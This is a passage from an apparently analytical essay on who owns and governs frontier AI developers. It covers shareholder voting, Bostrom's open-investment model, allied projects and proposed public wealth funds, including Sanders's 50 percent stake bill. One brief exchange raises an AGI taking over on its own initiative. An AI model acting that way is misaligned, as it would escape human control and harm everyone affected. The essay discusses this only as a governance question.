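Amazon's record is similar. In 2025, a proposal on how the company would keep its climate commitments while building data centres for AI received 23.2 percent of the vote, according to *amazon 2025 shareholder proposals* (2025), a list from ICCR, a coalition of mostly religious investors. A proposal on the use of data in AI received 10.8 percent, according to PRI's *Report on data usage oversight in AI offerings at AMAZON.COM, INC*. In May 2026, the board opposed all five shareholder proposals, and one for a workers' advisory council on AI failed, according to Quartr's *Amazon (AMZN) AGM 2026 summary* (2026).

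The content of the proposals matters as much as their vote counts. Nearly all of those in the table request a report or an assessment, on data, misinformation, water or oil. None would have given anyone the power to stop a training run or required an outside test for dangerous capabilities. If all of them had passed and every board had complied, investors would know more about some real harms, but the same people would still decide whether to release a model.

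A shareholder proposal may have an effect before anyone votes on it. In October 2025, Alphabet created a risk and compliance committee, which met once that year. The company then cited the committee as a reason to reject the proposal about the audit committee's charter. The board may have created the committee in response to investors.

### Directors, publicity and selling

Voting against directors can have more effect than voting for an advisory proposal. A nominee at Alphabet who fails to win a majority must offer to resign, although a board committee then considers the offer. Insiders hold more than half the votes, and no nominee came close to failing in 2026. John Hennessy, who chairs the governance committee, won 85 percent overall but only an estimated 54 percent when shares carrying ten votes each are excluded.

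Amazon has no shares with ten votes each, and investors ran a vote-no campaign there. Principles for Responsible Investment (PRI), an investor network, lets members publicise such campaigns. According to PRI's *Amazon Vote No on Directors (Jonathan Rubinstein)* (2026), the campaigners blamed the board's governance committee for leaving some shareholder proposals off the 2026 ballot. All 11 of Amazon's nominees won their seats.

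An investor whose private efforts fail can also announce its votes and reasons or recruit other shareholders. This does some damage to managers' reputations, and they may lose money if investors act together. Alex Friedman, co-founder of the data company Novata, proposes a formal version in his Irish Examiner essay *The Pope has moral power but won't set the global agenda*. By his figures, sovereign funds, public pension funds and large endowments manage more than $75 trillion. He wants a group of them to give money only to asset managers and companies that meet set standards on AI. Companies in high-risk fields would have to pass independent safety audits, and a neutral non-profit would pool the data.

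This goes well beyond an advisory vote, and it would matter most when a developer needs new money, as Anthropic and OpenAI both did in 2026. A large investor that made an audit a condition of buying their shares might have got one, if others weren't queuing to invest without conditions. An ordinary index fund can't really take part, because it has to buy what is in the index.

Friedman says there is no antitrust risk because American insurers have long pooled data through a similar non-profit, but pooling data is different from jointly refusing to invest. In 2024 Texas and ten other states sued BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, the three largest index managers, claiming that they had used their shareholdings together to reduce coal production. Fund trustees would probably want more reassurance than the insurance precedent gives.

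The last resort is divestment, or selling the shares. On the open market, another investor buys them, and the company neither gains nor loses cash. Mass selling could lower the share price and make it more expensive for the company to raise money later. But the seller gives up its votes, and a universal owner still bears any damage to the other companies it owns. It may also still be lending to the developers through bonds, which carry no vote at annual meetings. UAO Research cites a J.P. Morgan estimate that companies linked to AI would make up about 14 percent of the main US index of safer corporate bonds in 2026.

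### What Norway's fund asks, and how it votes

Norges Bank Investment Management runs Norway's oil fund, the world's largest single fund, worth about $2.3 trillion. The fund is a good test of universal ownership because it invests across the world's markets for one owner, the Norwegian state, and the state's spending rule is meant to preserve the fund for later generations.

In its 2023 statement on AI, which Majority Action quotes at length, the fund asks for much more than is in the American voting policies. It says boards should be accountable for the responsible development and use of AI and have enough expertise to oversee it. Companies should be able to explain how they designed, trained and tested their systems, and should assess the risks to people and society as well as to the business. They should put extra controls on systems that pose particularly severe risks and keep humans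 in effective control. The fund also wants outsiders to verify systems and audit risk management regularly, with companies giving auditors and regulators the information they need. A developer that did all this would be quite close to having an embedded evaluator.

The fund has less influence through its votes than through its requests. At Meta in May 2026, it withheld its vote from John Elkann, a director standing for re-election, and published its reasons, according to UAO Research. Elkann kept his seat with 82.7 percent of the votes. *Meta AGM Results* estimates that he would have had only 44.6 percent without Zuckerberg's shares. But the vote is weak evidence of shareholders' views on AI, because much of the opposition was probably due to Elkann's attendance. He was one of two directors who had attended fewer than 75 percent of their meetings the year before.

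UAO Research argues that a published objection does a board some harm even when the director stays. That may well be true, but the world's largest fund and a majority of Meta's outside votes could not remove one director who had missed many meetings, and winning a delay to a profitable model would be far harder.

UAO Research advises concentrating on companies where each share has one vote and a coalition could win. For frontier AI, that suggests focusing on Microsoft and Amazon, which supply and partly own OpenAI and Anthropic. Shareholders' influence would be indirect, since Amazon has no general vote at Anthropic, but they could still ask Amazon or Microsoft to put safety conditions in their computing contracts.

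### Who would pay for the effort

In *Index Funds and the Future of Corporate Governance* (2019), the law professors Lucian Bebchuk and Scott Hirst argue that index managers have too little reason to do stewardship well. The manager bears the cost, while most of the benefit goes to its clients and to competing funds that own the same companies.

In the earlier example, persuading the developer to wait raises the total value of listed companies by $30 billion. Suppose one manager's clients own 6 percent of every listed company and pay a fee of 0.05 percent a year. The clients gain $1.8 billion, but the manager's fees rise by only $900,000 a year. The manager would not win clients from its competitors, because their funds rise just as much. If the campaign annoys executives who choose their employees' pension provider, or politicians who dislike activist investors, the manager may earn more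 by doing nothing.

Gordon's approach partly answers this, since reducing a risk to the whole market brings in far more than improving one company does. A fund that invests its own money also has a different incentive. A pension fund with 1 percent of everything keeps the full $300 million it gains if the developer waits, enough to pay for many analysts. According to UAO Research, Norway's fund and some Canadian and Dutch pension funds put more into stewardship than most. Majority Action found US public pension funds more active on AI than the big asset managers, though this did not extend to the voting policies of the 25 largest pension funds. Bebchuk and Hirst's objection is serious for BlackRock and Vanguard, but much less so for a large public pension fund.

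### Damage that falls outside the portfolio

In "The Limits of Portfolio Primacy" (2023), Roberto Tallarita argued, mainly about climate change, that index funds bear only part of the damage companies do, because much of it falls on people and places outside their portfolios. His criticism also applies to pension funds.

Suppose instead that the early release does $200 billion of damage, with households and governments bearing $160 billion and other listed companies $40 billion. The fund, which owns 1 percent of every listed company, would lose $400 million on those companies and gain $500 million on the developer. It would have a financial reason to favor the release, even though the damage is four times the developer's $50 billion gain.

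When a company cuts costs by replacing staff with AI, a fund that owns shares in every employer may gain from the wages those workers lose. Pension fund trustees might reasonably care about the lost wages because their members are workers themselves, but that concern is about the members' lives outside the fund.

Tallarita also saw a conflict of duties. A big asset manager runs many funds. If the developer waited, a fund that holds only technology shares would lose while a whole-market fund would gain, and the manager owes a duty to the investors in both. A pension fund with a single portfolio mostly avoids this problem.

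The developer's directors have no duty to protect the rest of a shareholder's portfolio. James McRitchie, a Meta shareholder, sued the company's directors on the theory that they had harmed diversified investors by damaging the wider economy. The Delaware Court of Chancery dismissed his case in 2024, holding that directors owe their duties to shareholders as investors in that company, whatever else they own. Funds may still ask a board for restraint, and the board can agree if it thinks the company will benefit in the long run. Anthropic's directors have more freedom to agree because the company is a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance profit with a stated public purpose.

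Tallarita's objection is much weaker for a danger that would hit most listed companies at once, such as a major cyberattack or a financial crash. Universal owners therefore have a good reason to guard against some AI accidents, but only a weak reason to protect people whose losses don't affect share prices.

### Getting onto the ballot

American investors may also find it harder to put proposals to a vote. In September 2026 the chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) proposed to end the agency's oversight of shareholder proposals and leave it to the states, according to Reuters' *Microsoft to keep shareholder proposal rights through 2027* (2026). Critics expect the change, which has not been adopted, to sideline individual investors, religious groups and unions, who have filed shareholder proposals for decades.

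Companies had begun to test the limits before that. In August 2025, Microsoft asked the SEC to support its exclusion of a proposal for an independent chairman. *Shareholder Setback* (Grogan-Fenn, 2025) reported that the SEC had not answered when the government shutdown began in October, and that Microsoft left the proposal off the ballot anyway. Microsoft said the proposal had arrived late, which its author disputed. *Microsoft Aktie* (AktienCheck, 2026) reports that the December 2026 ballot includes a proposal to separate the jobs of chairman and chief executive.

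Microsoft has also agreed to keep the existing eligibility rules for shareholder proposals for another year, whatever the SEC does. It made the agreement with Paul Chesser of the National Legal and Policy Center, the conservative group behind the AI data proposal at Alphabet. The big funds depend less on proposals than small investors do, because they can vote against directors without filing one and can usually get a meeting with management.

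## Opening ownership of the leading developer to investors worldwide

Pension and index funds own AI developers because they own nearly every large listed company. A state could also try to spread ownership on purpose. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025), describes how that might work for artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means roughly AI that could transform the economy, the labour market and national security. In his model, one or more companies build AGI under ordinary corporate law, and people, funds and governments anywhere can buy their shares. The host country regulates and taxes the companies and promises not to seize them.

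Writing in mid-2025, he thought the world already roughly fit this model, so his paper is partly an argument for keeping things as they are. He suggests that anyone who likes the model should resist nationalisation, which may matter more than moving closer to the ideal.

### AGI Corp

Bostrom's fullest example is a single American company called AGI Corp. It lists on a stock exchange, and the first sale spreads the shares widely. Even rival powers may buy shares, perhaps up to 20 percent for any one country. Ideally, charities that aim to benefit all of humanity hold a significant portion. The board meets more often than most boards and has its own resources to monitor managers.

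Shares could carry different numbers of votes. In his illustration, a Class A share has one vote, a Class B share ten and a Class C share a thousand. Anyone may buy Class A shares. Class B and C shares could be limited to citizens of countries that accept a common framework for responsible AI, and Class C could serve as founders' shares. He says that profits and votes should "ideally" both be widely distributed, but these numbers would allow votes to be concentrated. If AGI Corp issued 990 million Class A shares and 10 million Class C shares, Class C holders would own 1 percent of the company and cast 91 percent of the votes.

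The US government would keep the power to block a product, or to halt work on more advanced models until the company met safety standards. It would promise not to nationalise the company, tax it punitively or force foreigners to sell their shares. A later government could break those promises, so Bostrom suggests spreading the data centres over several countries and perhaps giving foreign governments keys to them. For example, six countries could each hold a key, and the data centres would run only while at least three kept sending their approval. If the US government seized the company, it would then take four countries to shut the data centres down.

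The government could give AGI Corp a big lead by subsidising it, restricting its competitors' access to chips and letting it buy those competitors. These measures would not apply if several companies were competing, and Bostrom doesn't say whether a single leader or competition would be better. A single developer with a long lead could afford to stop and test its safeguards, while competition usually brings faster progress and better value for customers. He also leaves the content of the safety rules to governments and proposes the model only for the years before full superintelligence.

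### Compared with what?

Bostrom compares open investment with three kinds of government project. He judges each by how well it would hold up under extreme pressure, whether powerful people would have reasons to support it, whether it could be set up in time, and how widely it would share profits and influence.

A "Manhattan Project for AGI" would be an American state project, named after the secret programme that built the atomic bomb. Only a few congressional leaders knew that the original existed, and Harry Truman, the vice president, found out after Franklin Roosevelt died. Bostrom expects a listed company to be more open. He also likes that either the company or the government could refuse to go ahead, whereas a state project needs only the government's approval. Investors would pay for the company's work instead of taxpayers.

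Bostrom argues that open investment would also be less unequal than a national project. The Gini coefficient measures inequality from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to 1, when one person has everything. If Americans, who are 4.2 percent of the world's population, shared a national project equally and everyone else got nothing, the coefficient would be 1 − 0.042, or about 0.96. Bostrom's rough estimate for world share ownership is 0.90 to 0.92. The difference is small, but he expects taxes on profits and dividends to increase it.

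A "CERN for AGI" would be a joint laboratory like the one European states run for particle physics. He thinks it would be fairer to other countries than an American project, but slow to set up, expensive for governments, and bad at keeping secrets because its staff would come from all over the world.

Intelsat was a consortium of governments that built a satellite network, in which a country's votes depended mainly on how much it invested and how much it used the system. It is the closest of the three to Bostrom's model, but only governments could take part. He wants private investors as well, partly because influential people with their own money at stake would oppose a seizure. He concedes that a consortium might seem more legitimate, and that other countries might prefer it because the United States would collect most of the tax on AGI Corp. Neither a consortium nor open investment would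 by itself stop competing projects. For example, the Soviet Union built its own satellite network, Intersputnik.

Bostrom also thinks foreigners can rely on American property law more than on American treaties. In 1943 and 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill agreed in writing to cooperate on atomic energy, including after the war, but Congress cut Britain off in 1946. Congress can override a treaty by passing a later law, while the Constitution requires compensation when the government takes property, including a foreigner's shares. He admits exceptions, including laws the United States has used to freeze or seize foreign assets during national security crises. This exception is serious because a rival state would most need the protection during a crisis over AI.

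Bostrom tentatively concludes that the model "appears relatively attractive" next to alternatives that governments might really adopt, especially if AGI is only a few years away. He does not call it the best possible arrangement, and he told readers that he could easily imagine coming to favour something else. The paper doesn't address whether anyone should build AGI at all, and Bostrom accepts that people who want to stop it completely would need a different plan.

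### Objections from readers

Most people have no savings to invest. Bostrom agrees that this is unfair but asks what the alternative is. People in poor countries would probably have even less influence over an American state project, and governments, charities or religious organisations could buy shares for them. A state could also give its citizens shares for free. But each person's share would be small. At the offering price, all of Anthropic was worth about $1.1 trillion. Divided equally among the world's 8.2 billion people, that is about $135 each, and the shares the public bought in November come to about $11 each. Open investment would make a poor person much better off only if the company's value grew many times over and somebody had bought shares for her before it did. Bostrom considers futures so rich that a small gift from one generous shareholder would provide for everyone, but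 he does not rely on them.

Founders and early investors would gain the most. Wei Dai, who says he turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic when it was worth $1 billion, objected that the plan would reward people for making human extinction more likely. Bostrom replied that these people had invested under the existing rules, and that governments could still tax them more heavily, for instance with an extra 10 percent tax on incomes or capital gains above $1 trillion.

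Shares in AGI Corp do nothing for people who are harmed by the company but own none. One reader suggested making developers liable for AI catastrophes and near misses, with compulsory insurance. The model would allow such a law but does not include one.

Small shareholders would also have little say over the company. Bostrom responds that shares are only one half of the arrangement and government rules are the other. Unlike an ordinary shareholder, a foreign government could keep AGI Corp's products out of its market or, as a last resort, seize a data centre on its own territory.

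The host government might override the company without formally nationalizing it. Bostrom describes how the US government can already block foreign investors in defence contractors or limit what they learn, place its own staff in factories and make companies fill its orders first. Investors in AGI Corp could keep their shares and still lose much of what made them valuable. One reader thought that Donald Trump had already made American guarantees worthless to foreign governments. Bostrom called this an overstatement, since foreigners were still buying American assets. But people who buy Treasury bonds only need to trust the government to repay its debts, which is a much easier promise to keep than a promise not to interfere with AGI.

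The same problem would be worse in China, where investors have weaker legal protection. Bostrom said this makes a Chinese version less likely but not less desirable, because a version without reliable property rights wouldn't count as open investment. That is true by his definition, but it means the model is of little use if a Chinese company takes the lead.

Readers also worried that shareholders would press for speed. Bostrom can point to the two vetoes, and a single developer would at least have no close competitor to beat. However, the vetoes are less independent than they look. He wants political and business elites to own shares so that they will resist a seizure, but as one reader pointed out, anyone who owns part of a developer would lose money by supporting a law that lowers its value, such as a safety rule that delays a profitable model. If enough legislators and their donors held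 AGI Corp shares, the government might not use its veto.

Another reader objected that nothing in the paper would prevent an AGI from taking over on its own initiative. Bostrom answered that every governance model has this problem. His reply is fair for the three projects he considers, but an international agreement not to build such systems would address the problem more directly.

### After the listings of 2026

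In 2025 Bostrom wrote that AI companies had stayed private to avoid revealing plans to competitors, facing activist investors or weakening their founders' control. He also expected private capital to run short as costs reached hundreds of billions of dollars. Anthropic has since sought money from public investors while keeping its founders in control. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the company created five classes of common stock and put only one on sale.

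| Condition in Bostrom's model | Anthropic since November 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| Anyone can buy shares | Largely met, for people with savings and a brokerage account |
| The first sale spreads ownership widely | Partly met: the public offering was roughly 8% of the shares |
| Votes are widely spread | Not met: a company of the seven co-founders casts 50.1% of the general vote |
| Foreign states can invest | Partly met: Singapore's GIC has a stake, but US law can block or limit foreign holdings |
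| Governance is stronger than usual | Partly met: Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and a trust elects most directors |
| The host state promises not to seize the company | A listing adds no such promise |
| The host state sets safety rules | A listing brings disclosure rules, not rules about models |

Bostrom's example includes founders' shares with a thousand votes each, so his model technically allows Anthropic's arrangement, but the arrangement undercuts two of his arguments. One is that rival states might slow their own projects if they had a say in the leading one. According to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights through Founder LLC*, the founders' voting power does not depend on how much of the company they own, and new shares will not dilute it. A foreign government that bought a fifth of all the ordinary voting shares would cast about 10 percent of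 the general vote, which seems unlikely to persuade China to slow down.

His argument about inequality also suffers. Suppose that the other 49.9 percent of the votes were spread as evenly as world share ownership, with a Gini coefficient of 0.91. Once seven people hold the rest, the coefficient for votes is

$$1 - 0.499 \times (1 - 0.91) \approx 0.955,$$

which is almost the same as for an American state project. Profits would still be spread more widely.

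Alphabet, Meta and probably SpaceX fall short on votes for the same reason. OpenAI is still closed to most investors, but its nonprofit parent brings it closest to meeting the condition about charities.

### A project for allies

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024, online July 2025), Haydn Belfield proposes that the United States and its democratic allies build frontier AI together with the leading companies. He compares this to the F-35 fighter, which several allies helped pay for under American leadership. The partners would begin with a pilot, build larger computing clusters if it went well, and eventually bring in the remaining private projects. Allies would get access to the finished models, and Washington would probably make the decisions after consulting them.

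Belfield ranks private, national and allied projects on seven qualities. He puts the allied project first on five of them, including legitimacy and safety. It ranks behind a national project on security and last on feasibility, where private companies come first. These rankings are his own judgements, and he says he wants to contribute to the debate, not settle it. Bostrom gives much more weight to feasibility, which largely explains why he prefers companies.

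Bostrom and Belfield also disagree about rival countries. Bostrom would invite them to buy shares, while Belfield considers a joint project with China neither feasible nor desirable. Belfield's partnership has little to offer a country outside the alliance, and even allies might have no formal vote. But allies could leave, and some supply things the project could hardly do without, such as chips from Taiwan's factories and chip-making machines from the Dutch company ASML. The Netherlands would probably have more influence over an American AI project by threatening to withhold those machines than by buying a few percent of Anthropic.

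## Public wealth funds and government shareholdings

Under Bostrom's plan, people with no savings would own part of a developer only if someone bought the shares for them. The obvious candidate is their government, which could hold the shares for everyone in a public wealth fund. In 2026 OpenAI, Senator Bernie Sanders and President Donald Trump all showed interest in an American version, though the stakes they had in mind ranged from a few percent to half of each company.

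### Why the public might deserve a share

The best argument for a public stake is that the public already bears much of the loss if AI eliminates jobs or the boom ends in a crash, but has a much smaller share of the gains. This is because the richest tenth of American households own close to nine-tenths of household-owned stock, according to the Federal Reserve.

A public fund would also give the translator her hedge without requiring the $20,000 in savings, and it could do the same for children and people who will never open a brokerage account.

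Supporters also argue that the public helped to build AI. Public money supported neural network research for decades and paid for the early internet. The 2023 paper *Democratising AI* adds that generative AI gets value from training data that people took centuries to produce. Sanders calls AI "a public resource" for this reason.

I can't find a way to turn the public's contribution into a percentage. Governments usually recover what they spend on research and roads through taxes, without asking for shares, and much of the training data came from people outside the United States. The argument from people's exposure to AI's effects is stronger because it doesn't depend on who contributed what. But it supports paying the people who lose out, whereas an equal dividend would give a surgeon whose income has doubled as much as a translator who has lost her income.

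### Five designs

*Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), a policy paper OpenAI published in April, proposes a Public Wealth Fund that would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth. AI companies would provide part of the starting money, and the fund would invest in a broad mix of AI companies and other businesses, according to a summary by Corsummit. Sam Altman described the paper as a starting point, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI calls for robot taxes, a public wealth fund* (2026). In August, OpenAI followed the paper with grants to 14 outside projects, announced in *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026).

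Altman had already suggested something similar to the Trump administration in private in early 2025, saying that AI companies could donate shares to start a fund together, according to an unnamed source quoted in *Trump signals interest in US govt holding stakes in leading AI companies* (Dlouhy, Hordern and Ghaffary). Press reports in July 2026 put OpenAI's contribution at 5 percent, according to *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026). TIME later asked Trump why the government did not take shares in the leading AI companies. "I might," he answered. "Maybe I could do that." In the same interview he ruled out nationalising them, according to *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026). Anthropic and the administration have both denied discussing a stake in Anthropic. As of early December, OpenAI and the government have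 not announced a deal.

In a question to Trump, TIME compared the idea to the government's stake in Intel, the American chipmaker. In 2025 the government put $8.9 billion into Intel for about 9.9 percent of its common stock and took no board seat, according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*. The money came from grants the government had already awarded to Intel, and the government agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters. Trump told TIME that the stake had made about $60 billion. Even if his figure is right, most of that gain is a rise in the share price, and the deal pays no dividend to citizens.

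The Intel deal is one of many. In *President Trump's Equity Deals and the Senate Defense Bill*, the Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, counts 41 companies in which the administration has taken or sought a stake, although 22 of the deals had only been announced. Trump wanted a national sovereign wealth fund, but that would have required Congress to act, so his administration bought stakes one at a time. The Senate's defence bill would let the Pentagon keep buying stakes until 2037, but only in suppliers of minerals, materials, chemicals and batteries.

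*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) made an older proposal that involves no shares: AI companies would promise in advance to donate part of any extremely large profits for the benefit of humanity. The amount would depend on the company's annual profit as a fraction of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. A company would owe nothing on profits up to 0.1 percent of gross world product, 1 percent of profits between 0.1 and 1 percent, 20 percent of those between 1 and 10 percent, and 50 percent of anything above that.

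Sanders's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* is by far the most detailed of the five, and the only one written as a law. He released the text in June.

| Design | Source of the shares | Size | Votes | Payout | Who runs it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's Public Wealth Fund | AI companies provide part of the starting money; the fund then invests widely | Left open | Left open | Returns to citizens | A national manager |
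| Altman's reported offer | Gifts from developers | 5% of OpenAI; perhaps the same from others | Not settled | Not settled | Perhaps a federal fund |
| Sanders's bill | New shares, issued to pay a tax | 50% of each company | Half of every class | 5% of the fund's value a year | Seven commissioners |
| Intel stake | Shares in exchange for federal grants | About 10% | Mostly cast with the board | None to citizens | The federal government |
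| Windfall Clause | None; companies promise cash | 1% to 50% of profits above a threshold | None | Donations worldwide | Distributors still to be chosen |

### What 5 percent of OpenAI would pay

Investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion in March, which made a 5 percent stake worth $42.6 billion, or $125 for each of about 342 million US residents. Large funds often try to pay out about 4 percent a year so that the rest can keep up with inflation. At that rate, each resident would receive $5 a year.

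OpenAI's valuation has since risen to $1.25 trillion, according to *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* (2026). A 5 percent stake is now worth $62.5 billion, or about $183 per resident, and the annual payment would be about $7. If Anthropic also gave 5 percent, valued at its offering price, the payment would be about $14.

A fund would need about $8.6 trillion to pay everyone $1,000 a year at a 4 percent payout. If it held 5 percent of each developer, the developers together would have to be worth about $171 trillion, which is more than the world produces in a year. A 5 percent stake could matter if AI companies grow that large, but until then it would not replace anyone's wages.

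The fund could instead concentrate its payments on a smaller group, such as displaced workers. Four percent of $62.5 billion is $2.5 billion a year, enough to give 100,000 of them $25,000 each. None of the American proposals does this, perhaps because paying everyone is more popular and much easier to administer.

### Half of every company

Sanders's bill applies to companies with more than $200 million of annual receipts from AI data centres, AI computing equipment, advanced robotics or large AI models. Each would have to issue new shares to the Treasury until the Treasury held half of the company. A company with 100 shares would therefore have to issue another 100, which would halve every existing shareholder's percentage stake. The American Action Forum, a Washington policy group that opposes the plan, also points out this dilution.

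The Treasury would get half of every class of shares, including those with extra votes. A founder who casts 60 percent of a company's votes would be left with 30 percent, and the public fund would have 50 percent. The fund could then block a resolution that needs a majority, but it would need at least one more vote to pass one over everyone else's opposition.

Companies would also owe the tax on shares they issue later, including those they give to employees. Suppose a developer worth $100 billion raises $10 billion by selling new shares. It is now worth $110 billion, and the new investors own 9.1 percent. The fund must receive as many new shares as the investors bought, so its stake stays at 50 percent. The earlier private owners fall from 50 percent to 40.9 percent. An ordinary sale would have left them with 45.5 percent. Companies that need as much new money as OpenAI does would find this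 very expensive.

Seven commissioners would manage the fund, cast its votes and choose directors for the companies' boards. Their goals would be worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. The directors could pursue these goals even when they conflicted with the company's financial interests. Commissioners could not own shares in the companies, and could not take a job with one for five years after leaving. The president would nominate them from lists, four written by the Senate majority leader and three by the Speaker of the House. No more than four commissioners could belong to one party, but a party that controlled both chambers would write every list.

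The bill would give companies like Alphabet 90 days to separate their AI businesses from their other businesses. Read literally, it would also make Amazon and Google give up their stakes in Anthropic, because companies with other businesses could not own an AI company. The libertarian magazine Reason (2026) objects that the bill seizes property and adds a new regulator.

In *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, the senator's office values the fund at $7 trillion and promises each American more than $1,000 a year to begin with. A 5 percent payout would be $350 billion a year, or about $1,020 each, while a 4 percent payout would be about $820 each. Half of OpenAI and half of Anthropic would together be worth about $1.2 trillion, so the estimate must include a lot of chipmakers and cloud businesses.

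Finding the cash is harder. Under the bill, payouts cannot require the fund to sell shares, and Sanders told reporters that the money would come from the companies' dividends, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). Private owners of the other half would receive the same dividends, so the companies would have to pay out $700 billion a year for the fund to collect $350 billion. Sanders acknowledged that many AI companies make no profit yet. OpenAI had revenue of about $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*. Chipmakers earn much more, but they would have to pay out money they now use for research and factories. The $1,000 payment therefore depends on future dividends, and a high share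 price alone won't produce it.

His office also claims that the companies, not the government, will bear the loss if the shares fall. The government would have paid nothing for the shares, but the fund would bear half of any fall in the companies' value, and a smaller dividend would hurt families who had come to rely on it.

A congressional report warned that the bill could face constitutional challenges, according to IANS's *US bill seeks 50 pc stake in AI companies* (2026). One question is presumably whether a court would treat a demand for half of a company as a tax or as a seizure that requires compensation. In June the bill had little chance in a Republican Congress. Democrats have since won both chambers, with 56 Senate seats and at least 259 in the House, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). Sanders will have to reintroduce the bill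 when the new Congress begins in January. It could then get a serious hearing, but Trump could veto it, and many Democrats may not want to go nearly as far.

### Alaska's oil and OpenAI's shares

Nearly everyone who proposes an American fund mentions Alaska. In 1969 the state auctioned drilling rights at Prudhoe Bay for about $900 million and spent the money within a few years. In 1976 voters amended the constitution so that at least a quarter of oil royalties and certain other mineral revenues would go into a Permanent Fund. A state corporation invests the money in shares, bonds, property and other assets around the world. The legislature can spend the earnings but not the principal, and a law limits what it takes each year to about 5 percent of the fund's average value over several years. Part of that pays for state services. The rest goes to residents as a dividend, and politicians argue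 every year about how large it should be.

Alaska's Permanent Fund has over $89 billion and paid each eligible resident $1,000 in 2025, according to a summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*. The fund is worth about $120,000 for each of the state's roughly 740,000 people, while the reported OpenAI gift would be worth $183 per American. Alaska can pay a noticeable dividend because it has a lot of oil, few people and fifty years of savings.

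Alaska owns the oil under its land, and a royalty is the price it charges for that oil. The US government doesn't own OpenAI's models, and Sanders's claim that AI is a public resource is an argument for changing who owns them. A royalty is also a fraction of the oil's value, often an eighth, and the company owes it even in a year when it loses money, whereas a shareholder gets a dividend only if the directors decide to pay one. The AI equivalent of a royalty would be a charge on developers' revenue or on their use of computing power. Such a charge would have raised money from OpenAI in 2026, when a share in its profits would have raised none.

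Alaska also uses its fund to depend less on oil, by investing the oil proceeds in thousands of other assets. A fund that could never sell its AI shares, as Sanders proposes, would instead make the public more dependent on one industry. That can make sense as a hedge, but the hedge fails if the gains go to the companies that use AI instead of the developers. OpenAI's version would also own some companies that use AI, so it would still pay something in that case. I think OpenAI's design is better on this point, even though OpenAI's own shares might be only a small part of the fund.

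### Foreign states that already have stakes

While Washington discusses the idea, several foreign governments already own stakes in American AI developers. Singapore's GIC has invested $4.5 billion in Anthropic. Temasek, Singapore's other state investor, and the Qatar Investment Authority (QIA) have also bought stakes in the company. Abu Dhabi's MGX joined OpenAI's latest funding round in November, after co-leading an earlier one. Humain, an AI company owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign fund, invested $3 billion in xAI in February and expected its stake to convert into SpaceX shares, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026).

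These states bought their shares, unlike a government that receives them as a gift. GIC's investment returns help finance Singapore's budget, so Singaporeans may benefit from Anthropic's growth through public services. The rulers of Abu Dhabi and Saudi Arabia do not answer to voters for how they use their investment returns.

These investors have very little formal power over a developer. The OpenAI Foundation, Anthropic's trust and founders, and Elon Musk at SpaceX would still be in charge. Large private investors often negotiate extra rights, such as regular financial reports or the option to buy into later rounds, but the terms of these deals are mostly secret.

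American law discourages foreign states from seeking more than a passive stake in AI developers. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) can review even a small foreign investment in a company with sensitive technology if the investor would get a board seat, access to non-public technical information or a say in decisions about the technology. A state that wants its money accepted quickly therefore has good reason to stay passive. Gulf states have more influence as suppliers of capital, energy and data-centre sites than as shareholders, because a developer that needs tens of billions of dollars a year will want to stay on good terms with them.

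### Taxes could raise the same money

The US government already taxes corporate profits at 21 percent. Suppose a developer earns $100 before tax, pays $21 in tax, and distributes the remaining $79 to its shareholders. If the government owned 5 percent of the developer, it would receive $3.95. It could raise the same amount without becoming a shareholder by increasing the developer's tax rate to about 25 percent. On the same assumptions, Sanders's 50 percent stake would bring in $39.50, equivalent to raising the tax rate to about 60 percent.

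Roll Call reports that Dario Amodei has suggested taxes on the relevant companies, a higher capital gains tax or universal capital accounts. O'Keefe and colleagues concede that taxation might be better overall than the Windfall Clause they proposed.

Supporters of shares reply that a company can move its profits to a low-tax country, while a share is a claim on the whole company wherever it books them. Share prices also rise as soon as investors expect large profits, although a fund that cannot sell its shares gets no cash from this. Finally, citizens with a visible stake may defend it more firmly than they would defend a tax rate, which is part of why Autor and Thompson prefer capital to a basic income. I find this last argument the most convincing, but it is a guess about politics, and Alaska's yearly quarrels over the dividend show that even a popular fund isn't safe. If the aim is only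 to raise money, taxes achieve most of what shares would, and the government keeps what it has already collected if share prices fall.

### What a gift might buy

A company's leaders may give away $62.5 billion because they sincerely want the public to benefit. Axios' *Trump* (2026) reports that some in the industry also hope shared ownership would make AI less unpopular. Ethan Zuckerman suspects that AI companies may also be looking for insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own trouble making a profit (*Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, 2026).

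Giving the government a stake could easily be worth it for shareholders. If they give away 5 percent, they break even when the rest becomes 5.3 percent more valuable. A friendlier government might achieve that by dropping one expensive safety rule, or by making investors believe that it would never let the company fail. This would matter most just before a company first sells shares to the public, as OpenAI is now preparing to do.

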